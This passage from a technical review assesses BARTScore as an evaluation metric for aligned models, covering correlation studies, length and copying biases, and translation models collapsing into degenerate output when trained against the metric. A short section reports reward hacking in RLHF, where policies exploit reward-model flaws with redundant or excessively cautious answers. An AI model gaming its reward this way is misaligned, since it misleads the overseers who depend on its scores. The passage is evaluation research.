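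A metric that is instructed which quality to score can give a hypothesis different scores for fluency and accuracy. BARTScore takes no such instruction and uses the same faithfulness score for coherence, fluency and factual accuracy, so a low score does not show which of them is poor.

Instructions helped a little. Averaged over the 19 models, they raised the Spearman correlation on each of the four SummEval aspects by 0.01 to 0.02. Even so, BARTScore held up well:

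| Aspect | bart-large-cnn | GPTScore with instructions, mean of 19 models |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence (SummEval) | 0.425 | 0.402 |
| Consistency (SummEval) | 0.358 | 0.414 |
| Fluency (SummEval) | 0.381 | 0.372 |
| Relevance (SummEval) | 0.359 | 0.322 |
| Content coverage (REALSumm) | 0.429 | 0.398 |

Factual consistency was the only aspect on which the larger models did better on average. They also did somewhat better on the difficult XSUM summaries, where a 770-million-parameter version of FLAN-T5 had the highest correlation, 0.288.

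Model size alone made little difference. On NEWSROOM, the 350-million-parameter version of OPT, a family of open models, had a correlation of 0.715 with human ratings of coherence, and the 66-billion-parameter version had 0.728. For overall quality on a set of Chinese-to-English translations, the correlations were 0.325 and 0.353. Adding worked examples to the instruction, each pairing a text with a rewritten version, could help more. With 12 examples, the correlation for a version of GPT-3 rose from 0.326 to 0.391, the best result on the translation set, compared with 0.299 for the ParaBank2 version of BARTScore.

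Fu and colleagues also compared two versions of the largest GPT-3 model. The version tuned on human feedback did worse in most settings but better on summaries. Preference training therefore does not reliably make a model's probabilities a better measure of quality. Using a preference-trained model would also give up BART's independence from preference data.

GPTScore did not transfer reliably to other kinds of text. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), a paper on software engineering, reports Spearman correlations ranging from 0.47 on one task to −0.13 on another. This is a further reason to test a likelihood score on the task at hand.

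### Recent re-tests

Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *AllSummedUp*, reran BARTScore on SummEval and obtained correlations of 0.45 for coherence and 0.37 for relevance, close to the original results for bart-large-cnn. Their results were lower for factual consistency (0.24 instead of 0.382) and fluency (0.22 instead of 0.356). They cite differences in models and software versions as likely causes of such gaps across the metrics they tested. The method of computing the correlation can also matter. Fu and colleagues calculated it separately for each article's summaries and then averaged the results, which removes differences between easy and hard articles that would remain if all the summaries were pooled.

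The same experiment included G-Eval, which prompts an LLM judge to score each aspect. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the judge, G-Eval reached 0.62 for factual consistency and 0.55 for coherence, but −0.01 for fluency. BARTScore took about 32 seconds to score the whole dataset, while the judge needed roughly an hour or more for each aspect. BARTScore is therefore fast enough to run on every checkpoint, even if a team uses a judge or human raters for the final comparison.

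SummEval's summaries come from systems that were current in 2021 or earlier, and there is less evidence on the output of newer models. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) compared metrics with human ratings of how well 126 summaries covered the arguments in a debate. It used each metric as the similarity measure inside a larger formula, so it did not test BARTScore in its usual form. BERTScore did best of the six metrics, which included BARTScore, but its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.402. The researchers used LLM-based measures for the rest of their evaluation.

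On longer documents, *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 automatic metrics and several LLM-based evaluators with human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries. Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE correlated weakly or even negatively with the human ratings. Neural metrics designed for particular tasks and LLM-based evaluators did much better, especially on linguistic quality. Some of the documents ran to 27,000 words, and BART could process only the first few hundred words of each.

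BARTScore remains in use despite the limited evidence. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025), which covers a competition on writing meeting minutes, used BARTScore computed from reference to hypothesis, alongside ROUGE and BERTScore. The paper describes automatic evaluation of such summaries as a "noisy proxy" for quality. A BARTScore on a current model's output is also best treated as a noisy proxy unless the paper reporting it shows how well it agreed with human ratings of that output.

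### Deciding between two similar systems

An alignment paper usually compares two models, the policy and the SFT model, and they may be close in quality. Published correlations come from outputs that vary much more. The correlation falls when the outputs are more alike, even if the metric's errors stay the same size. If $r$ is the Pearson correlation on the full set and $u$ is the spread of quality in the narrower set as a fraction of the original spread, the new correlation is

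$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.65, about what plain BARTScore achieved on NEWSROOM, drops to 0.39 when the spread is halved and to 0.21 when it is quartered. Yuan and colleagues saw the same effect in practice when they restricted the translation data to the top-ranked systems. BARTScore's correlations fell less steeply than those of the other metrics, and only COMET's remained higher. *References Matter* (2025) cites earlier work by Peyrard on this problem, which found that summarisation metrics diverge from one another as summaries improve.

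Averaging over many prompts can make up for a weak correlation if the metric's errors are random. Suppose the policy's answers are better than the SFT model's by 0.2 standard deviations of quality, and BARTScore has a correlation of 0.36 with quality, as on SummEval's relevance ratings. The expected difference in BARTScore is then 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 standard deviations of the score. If all the scores are independent, it takes about 1,500 prompts for that difference to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. With a perfect measure of quality, it would take about 190. Finding no significant change in BARTScore on 200 prompts is therefore very weak evidence that quality hasn't changed.

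Errors that favour one of the two models do not average out. Preference training often changes the style of all of a model's answers, for instance by making them longer. If the new style alone lowers BARTScore by 0.1 standard deviations, the expected difference in the example changes from +0.072 to −0.028. The better model then gets the lower score, and adding prompts only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The metric's reliability can also depend on how a system writes. Yuan and colleagues found that BARTScore was worse at ranking systems that copy sentences from the article than systems that write their own.

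A high correlation across 16 or 24 other systems cannot rule out such a shift between these two models. A team can check for one by having people compare the two models' answers to a sample of the prompts, without knowing which model wrote which, and seeing whether BARTScore is higher for the model they prefer.

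## Agreement with judgement on answers to instructions

Users of an aligned model ask for gift ideas, advice and cover letters as well as summaries and translations. A request for a gift idea, advice or a cover letter can have hundreds of quite different good answers. Two studies, one in 2023 and one in 2024, tested BARTScore on broad mixtures of requests. It did moderately well in both but had trouble distinguishing among the best answers or the best models.

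### Picking the best of eleven answers

In *LLM-BLENDER*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) wanted to combine several language models by choosing the best answer to each request. They assembled MixInstruct, a set of 110,000 requests with one reference answer each, and ran 11 open models on it, including Vicuna and Alpaca. For each of 5,000 test requests, ChatGPT compared all 55 pairs of answers, and the number of wins determined each answer's rank.

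BARTScore had the highest Pearson correlation with ChatGPT's ranking among the conventional metrics, at 0.385. BLEURT had 0.341, BERTScore 0.323 and BLEU 0.287. These correlations are probably all inflated, because ChatGPT also saw the reference when it compared answers. ChatGPT or GPT-4 had written about 93% of the references in the collection, so the metrics mostly measured similarity to text from the judge or a closely related model. Jiang and colleagues could not afford a large human evaluation, and agreement with people may be lower.

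They also measured what happens when a team always takes the answer that a given method prefers:

| Method of choosing | Average rank according to ChatGPT | Average BARTScore |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.14 | −3.76 |
| Always Open Assistant, the best single model | 3.90 | −3.45 |
| Highest BARTScore | 3.69 | −2.87 |
| Trained pairwise ranker | 3.20 | −3.14 |
| ChatGPT's own top choice | 1.00 | −3.33 |

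Choosing answers by BARTScore was only slightly better than always using Open Assistant's answer, even though BARTScore had access to the reference. The answers ChatGPT ranked first had an average BARTScore 0.43 higher than random answers. Switching from those to the answers with the highest BARTScore raised the average by another 0.46, but worsened the average rank from 1 to 3.69. Some of this is because choosing the highest scores favours answers that scored well by chance, but a substantial rise in BARTScore can still accompany either better or worse answers.

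The pairwise ranker, in effect a learned reward model that compares two answers at a time, was trained on labels recording which of two answers had the higher BARTScore. At test time it processed only the request and the answers, without the reference, yet its correlation with ChatGPT's ranking was 0.470, well above BARTScore's own. A likely explanation is that each reference is just one of many possible good answers. Without the reference as input, the ranker had to learn what brings answers close to references in general, so the quirks of individual references averaged out. If so, much of BARTScore's error on open-ended requests comes from relying on a single reference, and replacing BART with a better language model would not remove that error.

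A likelihood score that used no reference did much worse. It measured how predictable each word of an answer was from the other words, and its correlation with ChatGPT's ranking was zero. This suggests that fluency alone hardly distinguishes good answers from bad ones when all the candidates come from competent models. The score also ignored the request, so this result does not test BARTScore from source to hypothesis.

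Averaging over the test set improved agreement, as expected. Average BARTScore put 47 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order as ChatGPT's average rank. However, some of the eight errors involved models that ChatGPT separated clearly. ChatGLM scored higher than Alpaca (−3.52 against −3.57), although Alpaca's average rank was a full place better (4.62 against 5.63). A difference of 0.05 could easily put a policy and its SFT model in the wrong order too.

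### Ranking twelve models

*SEMSCORE* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared metrics with human ratings of 12 models' answers to 252 requests. The requests ranged from blog post suggestions to code and formal logic, and each had one expert-written reference answer. The models ranged from GPT-3 and LLaMA without instruction tuning to GPT-4. Ratings from A to D for eight of the models came from an earlier study, and one expert did most of the rating for the other four. The correlations below are between the models' average metric scores and their average human ratings. SemScore, the paper's proposed metric, represents the whole answer and the whole reference as vectors and measures the angle between them.

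| Metric | Kendall | Pearson | Pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 0.879 | 0.970 | 4 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 0.944 | 5 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.788 | 0.933 | 7 |
| BARTScore, bart-large-cnn | 0.788 | 0.621 | 7 |
| BARTScore, ParaBank2 version | 0.697 | 0.884 | 10 |
| BLEU | 0.667 | 0.865 | 11 |

With so few models, the difference between the Kendall figures is smaller than it looks, since SemScore ordered only three more pairs of models correctly than BARTScore did. BARTScore also has a low Pearson coefficient, which means that bart-large-cnn ordered the models reasonably well but spaced them badly. A gap twice as wide in BARTScore therefore need not reflect twice the improvement. The ParaBank2 version spaced the models better but ordered them worse, so it is unclear which checkpoint suits chatbot answers.

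Easy comparisons, such as GPT-4 against plain GPT-3, also contribute a good deal to the Kendall coefficient of 0.788. BARTScore with bart-large-cnn put seven pairs of models in the wrong order, all of them no more than two places apart in the human ranking. There are 21 such pairs, so it got a third of them wrong. Both versions of BARTScore ranked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, above GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, although the raters preferred the two newer models.

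### How a good answer gets a low score

One request in the SemScore data is for what people usually say when someone arrives safely. The reference is "Glad you made it safe and sound." The human rater gave an A to one model's answer, "Thank goodness you arrived without any issues", but its BLEU score was only 6.57 out of 100. BARTScore should handle this answer better, because BART can recognise a paraphrase. "Welcome home!" would be just as good an answer, but it is not a paraphrase of the reference. BART would probably assign a low probability to each given the other, so precision and recall would both be low.

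Correct content that the reference lacks can also lower the score. *BALSAM* (2025), a benchmark for Arabic language models, gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Paris". One model gave that one-word reply, others wrote 25 words or more, and the metrics scored the short reply higher. With BARTScore, the effect depends on the scoring direction. Suppose a 10-token answer has a precision of −1.5, and the policy adds 20 tokens of accurate explanation that average −3 because the reference contains nothing like them. The precision of the longer answer is (−15 − 60)/30 = −2.5, one point lower, but recall would change much less.

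Models can appear to differ in quality because their answers differ in length. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from five models of 7 to 10 billion parameters to questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, and used the forum's own replies, a median of 14 per question, as references. All five models were told to stay under 50 words, but Qwen2.5 averaged 12 words and Llama 3.1 averaged 33. The largest gap between models in BERTScore precision was 0.63 standard deviations, but controlling for length reduced it to 0.09. Three LLM judges also found only small differences between the models, so the original gap probably reflected length rather than quality. The study did not include BARTScore, but BARTScore precision is also an average over the tokens of the answer and could be distorted by length in the same way.

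The same study scored each answer against replies to a different question to find out how high a metric's scores are when the content does not match at all. A team can run this test on BARTScore with almost no extra work by pairing every answer with the reference for another request, then recalculating the difference between the policy and the SFT model. If most of the difference remains, it comes from length or style, because the references are now unrelated to the answers.

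Refusals are a problem for alignment work because preference training often changes how many requests a model declines. If the reference complies with a harmful request, a model that rightly refuses gets a low score. If the reference is a refusal, a stock apology will probably get a high score, while an answer that explains the danger and offers a safe alternative may not. Recent meta-evaluations offer little guidance. Krishnappa and colleagues dropped every question that any of the five models had refused, which reduced their set from 15,000 to 11,528. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, also removed refusals before comparing metrics with human ratings. A sensible precaution is to report each model's refusal rate separately, calculate BARTScore only on the requests that both models answered, and state how many remain.

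### Newer models and better references

Xian and colleagues asked people to rate 2,079 answers from seven language models, including Llama 3, for correctness and informativeness. They did not test BARTScore, but they found that BERTScore's agreement with the ratings varied greatly with the type of question. Its Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.555 on WikiEval, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia pages, and −0.244 on ANTIQUE, a set of open questions from the Yahoo! Answers forum. A GPT-4 judge with detailed criteria reached 0.852 on ANTIQUE but only 0.490 on WikiEval.

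BERTScore's overall correlation on ANTIQUE was −0.244, but its correlations for the seven models taken one at a time ranged from −0.10 to 0.26, with a mean of about 0.02. The negative overall figure therefore seems to come from pooling all the answers. If so, the models that people rated higher tended to receive lower BERTScores. An alignment team using the metric to compare two models would have been misled more often than a team using it to compare two answers from the same model.

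*OpeNLGauge* (2025) reports an average Spearman correlation of 0.263 between BARTScore and human ratings of replies from dialogue systems about restaurants and hotels, compared with 0.172 for BERTScore and 0.359 for GPT-4 as a judge. On HANNA, a collection of short stories, BARTScore's correlation was almost the same, 0.268, but word-overlap metrics did better, with 0.336 for BLEU and 0.391 for ROUGE-1. A small LLM judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, did worse than BARTScore on both, with 0.108 and 0.150. BARTScore remains a standard point of comparison for new likelihood metrics, and *DiffScore* (2026) calls it the "primary comparison target".

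Open requests may be less of an obstacle when the references are good. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often BLEU gave the higher score to the answer users preferred, on 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 74.2% of the time with five references from different models. A reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed 76.7% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer would have agreed 65.1% of the time. BERTScore and ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU. There is no BARTScore result, but the same references would probably be at least somewhat useful for BARTScore too.

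The gain depended on which model wrote the reference. With references from a model of only half a billion parameters, BLEU's agreement with users fell to 60.9%, lower than that of choosing the longer answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much stronger model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and agreement was 69.5%. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between the gap in length and BLEU's agreement with users. A team that generates references should therefore keep them close in length to the answers it expects to score.

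A human-written reference is not always better for these metrics. *HREF* (2024) found that word overlap and embedding similarity agreed with people more often when a model had written the reference, whereas LLM judges did better with a human-written one. Model answers probably resemble one another in layout and phrasing, which helps metrics that reward similarity. Benchmarks for instruction following have largely abandoned such metrics because acceptable answers vary so much, but *RevisEval* (2024) found that they became informative again when the references closely matched the answers.

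Model-written references can make BARTScore a less independent check. The strongest models have usually gone through preference training themselves, so a rising BARTScore may partly mean that the policy has come to write like another preference-trained model. The same concern applies to human references that ChatGPT has rewritten.

### Code and languages other than English

The standard BART checkpoints learned from English prose, so code and other languages are a hard test for them. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used five code models to write comments for source files in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese. Native speakers with programming experience labelled all 12,500 comments as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They judged 64% of the English comments correct but only 12% of the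 Chinese ones.

BARTScore did not clearly separate the three labels in any of the languages. Even strings of random tokens received scores that overlapped considerably with those of real comments, although the overlap was smaller than for BERTScore.

Katzy and colleagues then recalculated BARTScore with more than 30 models, including multilingual models, single-language models and models trained on code. For each model, they derived the cut-off scores that best matched the three labels and measured how well the resulting classifications agreed with the experts'. They appear to have derived the cut-offs from the same comments they then classified, which would, if anything, overstate the agreement. On average, the BARTScore versions still agreed with the experts less than the BERTScore versions did in all five languages. Specialised models did not consistently improve agreement, so switching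 to a Polish BART for Polish text would not reliably help.

Giving the scoring model the whole file did not help either. Agreement fell sharply for every BARTScore version, in some cases to the level of guessing, even though whether a comment is correct depends on the code around it. Noise was also harder to detect when its tokens came from the surrounding code than when they came from the model's whole vocabulary. Katzy and colleagues take this as a hint that the scores depend more on the presence of expected tokens than on whether those tokens form a meaningful sentence.

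LLM judges agreed better with the experts. The best reached a weighted kappa of 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On Chinese code comments, however, every judge stayed below about 0.3, so a team would have needed human raters for those.

Other technical writing causes similar problems. *Beyond Text Matching* (2026), which covers text that helps engineers understand compiled programs, attributes the failures of traditional metrics to incomplete references and to correct answers worded differently from the reference. It also finds that LLM judges sometimes rewarded fluent statements that the code didn't support. For laboratory recipes, *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that correlations with expert scores were as high as 0.80 for a GPT-4o judge but indistinguishable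 from zero for BLEU and ROUGE-L.

Answers to chatbot requests about code may be somewhat easier to score. In the Chatbot Arena data, BLEU with a Claude reference agreed with reward models best on writing and code, and poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look entirely different. However, agreement with a reward model is weaker evidence than agreement with people, especially for a metric that is supposed to catch the reward model's errors.

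### Where the check is worth running

BARTScore is most useful when the request or a good reference largely determines what the answer must contain. Examples include summarising a supplied document, translating, rewriting an email and answering a factual question in a paragraph. In *CUS-QA* (2025), where most answers contain names of people or places, most automatic metrics followed human ratings closely when whole systems were compared, although BERTScore sometimes had a negative correlation. If the answer is only a name or a date, checking for an exact match is simpler and probably better. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, Xian and colleagues found that exact match had a correlation of 0.414 with human ratings, while BERTScore had a correlation of 0.162.

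BARTScore with a single reference is hardly worth reporting for advice, opinions, brainstorming and stories. It may be worth trying with several strong references of suitable length if the team first confirms, on a sample of its own requests, that the score agrees with human choices. Mathematics, requests that a model should refuse, and languages other than English need a different measure. The team can check exact answers for mathematics, but refusals and other languages need human raters or an LLM judge that the team has tested on that kind of material.

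Test sets for aligned models usually mix all these kinds of request, so a single average can be misleading. If the policy writes better summaries but gives longer advice than the references do, a spurious loss on advice can cancel the gain on summaries. A paper should report results for each type of request, and its authors should decide which types count as evidence before they calculate the scores.

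## What a likelihood score gets wrong, and what happens when it is optimised

A text's average log-probability rises whenever it gains tokens that are easier to predict than its existing tokens are on average. The four-token example used earlier averages −1.151, a typical token probability of 0.32. Adding four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, while leaving the original four unchanged, lowers the sum of the log-probabilities from −4.605 to −5.026 but doubles the number of tokens, so the average rises to −0.628. Adding 40 such tokens instead would raise it to −0.20. Any addition with a typical token probability above 0.32 would raise this score, even if it added no information.

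A policy that has learned to write long answers might end each one by restating it and offering further help. BART can probably predict these endings easily after their first few words, so the habit that raises the policy's reward could also raise its BARTScore.

Longer answers may also score higher because early tokens make up a smaller share of them. *DiffScore* reports that BARTScore gives roughly the first five tokens of a summary lower scores than later ones, because BART has little preceding text from which to predict them. If the first five tokens average −4 and the rest average −1.5, a 20-token answer scores −2.13 and a 200-token answer scores −1.56, even when both are equally well written.

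These effects apply to faithfulness and precision. Under recall, padding earns nothing directly, but it may also cost nothing.

Yuan and colleagues grouped translations by reference length to check whether length affected BARTScore's reliability. They found that its agreement with human ratings was steadier across the groups than that of other metrics. However, the longest references had only about 54 words, and the test varied the length of the reference rather than the amount of padding in the hypothesis. The result is therefore weak evidence that BARTScore stays reliable when a policy turns a 100-word answer into a 400-word one.

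### Copying from the source

Text copied from the source is easy to predict from the source, so copying should raise a faithfulness score. *DiffScore* gives an example of two SummEval summaries with nearly the same average score, though human raters gave one 5 out of 5 for coherence and the other 1 out of 5. The scores come from the paper's own method, which, like BARTScore, measures how predictable each token is. The incoherent summary includes the article's opening sentence almost word for word, including the garbled remains of the "(CNN)" label, and ends with a stray question. It averaged −2.34, slightly better than the coherent summary's −2.39.

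Yuan and colleagues compared BARTScore's ranking of 24 REALSumm systems with people's. Ten of the systems copy sentences from the article and 14 write their own. BARTScore was weak at ranking the ten that copy, but Yuan and colleagues expected this to matter less as more systems wrote their own summaries.

That result does not show that copying inflates the score, because Yuan and colleagues used the recall direction for REALSumm, in which BART never predicts the copied sentences. The systems that select sentences may be harder to separate because they all draw on the same article and often choose some of the same sentences. A policy that starts to copy may still score higher on faithfulness while BARTScore becomes worse at ranking its outputs.

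BARTScore may miss some reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO, on general dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. They describe reward-hacked responses as well formed but less relevant to the request, for example because they are redundant or excessively cautious. If a redundant summary repeats parts of the post, BART will predict those parts easily, so the reward and the faithfulness score could rise together while the summary gets worse. This is an inference from how BARTScore works, not a published finding.

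A team can measure copying directly as the share of four-word sequences in each answer that also appear in the source. If that share is much higher for the policy than for the SFT model, a gain in faithfulness is weak evidence of better summaries.

### Scoring each token from both sides

*DiffScore* traces part of the problem to BART's left-to-right order, which means the first word of a sentence is scored without using the words after it. It proposes using a masked diffusion model instead, a language model trained to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a text. The method hides a random selection of the hypothesis's tokens, averages the log-probabilities the model assigns them, and repeats this with 20 different selections. Each hidden token has visible text on both sides, and the share of hidden tokens varies from a few to nearly all.

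The main version uses LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same CNN/DailyMail summaries as bart-large-cnn. It agreed with human ratings better than BARTScore on most tests:

| Test | BARTScore | DiffScore, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, mean Kendall | 0.342 | 0.356 |
| Summaries, mean of 12 tests | 0.519 | 0.544 |
| Data to text, mean Spearman | 0.240 | 0.310 |
| Factual consistency (SummEval) | 0.384 | 0.486 |
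| Coherence (SummEval) | 0.441 | 0.386 |

The gain in factual consistency is substantial, but on translation the method orders fewer than one extra pair in a hundred correctly, and agreement on coherence fell. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from two-sided context, because LLaDA is about 20 times the size of BART. With Dream, another masked diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, the same method only roughly matched BARTScore after fine-tuning. Matching BARTScore with a model many times larger is not clearly an improvement, although the paper takes the result as evidence that the method works with different models.

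The evidence on position is mixed too. The standard deviation of token scores at a given position was 2.31 under DiffScore and 5.61 under BARTScore. After adjustment for the metrics' different scales, the measure of positional bias was nearly the same, at 0.174 for DiffScore and 0.181 for BARTScore.

A test with 200 pairs of invented sentences showed a clearer weakness of BARTScore, its sensitivity to sentence structure. Each pair stated one fact in two ways, such as "Daphne Barrington authored 'Shattered Light'" and its passive equivalent. A metric that depended only on content would rank the facts in the same order either way. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.267 for BARTScore and 0.471 for DiffScore. BARTScore can therefore change when a policy's style changes but its content stays the same.

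DiffScore took 0.88 seconds per summary on one data-centre graphics card, while BARTScore took 0.01. Scoring two models on 1,000 prompts would take about half an hour with DiffScore instead of 20 seconds, which is short enough for a final comparison.

Two-sided context is unlikely to solve the padding problem, because DiffScore still averages log-probabilities. If an answer repeats a phrase ten times and the method hides half the tokens, the visible copies make most of the hidden tokens easy to predict. Repetition might even score better than it does under BARTScore.

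### Giving serious errors more weight

BARTScore penalises errors only by how improbable they are, whether the error is a wrong name or an awkward preposition. Lu and colleagues designed BARTScore++ to separate serious errors from minor ones. It finds the token with the lowest probability and takes BART's ten most likely alternatives at that position. It then tries deleting the token, replacing it with an alternative, or inserting an alternative, and keeps the edit that gives the highest BARTScore. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, or stops early if the score falls.

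Let $y$ be the original hypothesis, $y^*$ the corrected one and $r$ the reference, and let $B(y, r)$ be the BARTScore of $y$ given $r$. Lu and colleagues measure obvious errors by how much the corrections raised the score, and subtler ones by how far the corrected text still falls short of the reference:

$$D_{\text{exp}} = B(y^*, r) - B(y, r) \qquad D_{\text{imp}} = B(r, r) - B(y^*, r)$$

The final score is $-(\omega_{\text{exp}} D_{\text{exp}} + \omega_{\text{imp}} D_{\text{imp}})$. If both weights are 1, $B(y^*, r)$ cancels out, leaving the plain BARTScore minus the reference's own score. The correction therefore affects the result only when the weights are unequal.

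In one Chinese-to-English example, the reference translation describes a "grand opening ceremony" for an airport. One system wrote that a "commissioning ceremony" was "held ceremoniously", which is clumsy but roughly right. Another mistranslated the event as a "delivery ceremony" and left out that it was grand. Expert raters strongly preferred the first translation, but it got a lower BARTScore (−1.544) than the second (−1.375), evidently because BART gave the clumsy wording a lower probability than the wrong word.

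The correction procedure changed nothing in the clumsy translation, so $D_{\text{exp}}$ was 0 and $D_{\text{imp}}$ was 0.827. For the mistranslation, the values were 0.491 and 0.168. With a weight of 1.4 on obvious errors, the scores became −0.827 and −0.855, which put the better translation ahead. Any weight below about 1.34 would have left the order wrong. Lu and colleagues found that the best weight varied between 1 and 1.4 depending on which systems they compared, so a team could not safely choose a weight without human ratings.

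The overall gains were small. On translations from five widely used languages, the average Kendall coefficient rose from 0.107 to 0.115. On Rank19, the share of correct choices between true and false sentences rose from 83.65% to 84.18%. On 373 items, that is two more correct choices than plain BARTScore made and about one more than people made, although Lu and colleagues say it beats the human baseline "by a large margin".

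As they acknowledge, the procedure relies on BART's probabilities both to find errors and to correct them, so an error to which BART assigns a high probability may survive. A preliminary test also excludes badly garbled translations from correction. If an excluded text keeps its original wording, $D_{\text{exp}}$ is zero and the method adds no penalty, even if the text is complete nonsense with a high BARTScore.

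### Tests with altered texts

A more direct way to study a metric is to damage a text in a known way and see whether the score falls. *DiffScore* includes two such tests on SummEval. One replaced each summary with a good summary of a different article. The other kept the right summary but swapped words, changed articles and prepositions, repeated words and made small deletions. The paper scored each text with its source and again without any source, and reports the following averages for BARTScore:

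| Summary | Given the source | Without a source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.36 | −3.97 | 2.61 |
| From a different article | −4.23 | −3.97 | −0.26 |
| Right article, damaged wording | −3.01 | −5.28 | 2.27 |

BARTScore passed both tests in that each kind of damage lowered the score given the source. Damaged wording lowered it by 1.65 points and a wholly irrelevant summary lowered it by 2.87. A score between these extremes could therefore come from poor grammar, poor relevance or both.

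The last column shows pointwise mutual information, which is how much more predictable the source makes the summary. It fell to about zero for the irrelevant summaries but stayed high for those with damaged wording, so it helps to tell the two apart.

This difference also helps against padding. Suppose the four-token example averages −1.151 given the source and −3.151 without it, a difference of 2. Adding four tokens that have a probability of 0.9 in both cases raises the averages to −0.628 and −1.628. The BARTScore improves, but the difference drops to 1, because the source does not make the new tokens any more likely. Calculating the difference takes only one extra run of BART per answer. It does not help against copying, since copied text is much more predictable with the source than without it.

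These tests did not include negation or answers that stop midway, and BARTScore probably handles both badly. Inserting "not" can reverse an answer's meaning, but, like a wrong name, it is a single improbable token that barely changes a long answer's average. An answer that stops halfway is an extreme omission, which only recall is likely to detect. A team can measure both effects by negating one key sentence in each of 50 good answers and cutting another 50 in half.

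BARTScore may also have social biases. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Sun and colleagues that found more social bias in metrics built on pretrained models, such as BERTScore, than in traditional ones, and BARTScore also uses a pretrained model. A simple first test would be to change only the names or pronouns in a set of answers, along with any matching ones in the source or reference, and compare the scores.

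### Training a translation model on BARTScore

All of these tests use texts chosen in advance. Optimising a model against the metric is a harder test, because training can lead the model to high-scoring texts that nobody thought to include. Yan and colleagues did this with six metrics and six translation directions, pairing English with German, Chinese and Finnish.

They first trained an ordinary translation model for each direction on between 1.3 and 4.3 million sentence pairs. Then they continued the training with minimum risk training, which uses a metric as the goal. For each source sentence $x$, the model produced 12 candidate translations, and the metric scored each candidate $\hat{y}$ to give a loss $\Delta(\hat{y}, y)$, which is larger for worse scores against the reference $y$. Training then reduced the expected loss:

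$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\hat{y} \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} P(\hat{y} \mid x; \theta) \, \Delta(\hat{y}, y)$$

Here $P(\hat{y} \mid x; \theta)$ is the probability that the model gives to a candidate, and $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is the set of candidates. The model can reduce its expected loss by moving probability towards candidates that score well on the metric. This resembles preference training with BARTScore in place of the reward model, but without a penalty for drift.

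For translation into English, the team used the F score with bart-large-cnn. For translation out of English, they used a multilingual version of BART to predict the translation from the source. They kept the checkpoint with the highest score on the metric they were optimising and recorded how much all the metrics had changed:

| Direction | BARTScore | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +92% | −100% | −574% |
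| German to English | +39% | −100% | −548% |
| English to Chinese | +89% | −100% | −496% |
| Chinese to English | +37% | −98% | −621% |
| English to Finnish | +83% | −100% | −265% |
| Finnish to English | +1% | −8% | −3% |

Because BARTScore is negative, a 92% rise means it moved 92% of the way to zero. For example, a score of −2 would become −0.16, raising the typical token probability from 0.14 to 0.85. A fall of more than 100% in COMET means the score changed from positive to negative. In five of the six directions, the model's translations became worthless while BARTScore rose steeply. The English-to-German model reached its peak BARTScore in less than one pass through the training data.

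The translations confirm the collapse. The German-to-English model's most common output was the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times, which it gave for 141 of the 3,003 test sentences. It gave a shorter version for another 137. Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations, because they score well whatever the source sentence is. After a few repetitions, the next "Mallorca!" is very easy to predict, so each one raises the average log-probability towards zero, the highest possible score.

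The team also trained a model on recall alone. That model learned suffixes it could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score, which confirms the expectation that recall does not penalise added text.

Finnish to English is an exception that the mechanism alone does not explain. BARTScore rose by only 1.2% and the other metrics fell slightly. This kind of training can only reinforce outputs that appear among the 12 candidates, and the model may never have produced anything like a universal translation.

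### Explanations and repairs

Yan and colleagues suggest that the fault comes from using generation probability to measure quality. Translation models sometimes produce repeated simple words early in training, and such a metric tends to give high scores to text that is easy to generate. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. Replacing BARTScore's average with a sum, for example, would have shown how much the averaging contributed.

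BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, failed differently. The English-to-German model trained to optimise it learned to produce a fluent but slightly garbled hotel review, which scored 0.87 out of about 1 even when the reference was just "123". The translation training data contained many hotel reviews, which probably made this review easy for the model to find.

The team tested two repairs, but only for BLEURT, on English to German. One combined the metric with the original training objective, which raises the probability of each token in the reference translation:

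$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1 - \lambda) \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, the collapse disappeared and scores on the metrics trained on human ratings improved. The added term keeps the model close to known good translations, somewhat as the drift penalty keeps a policy close to its SFT model.

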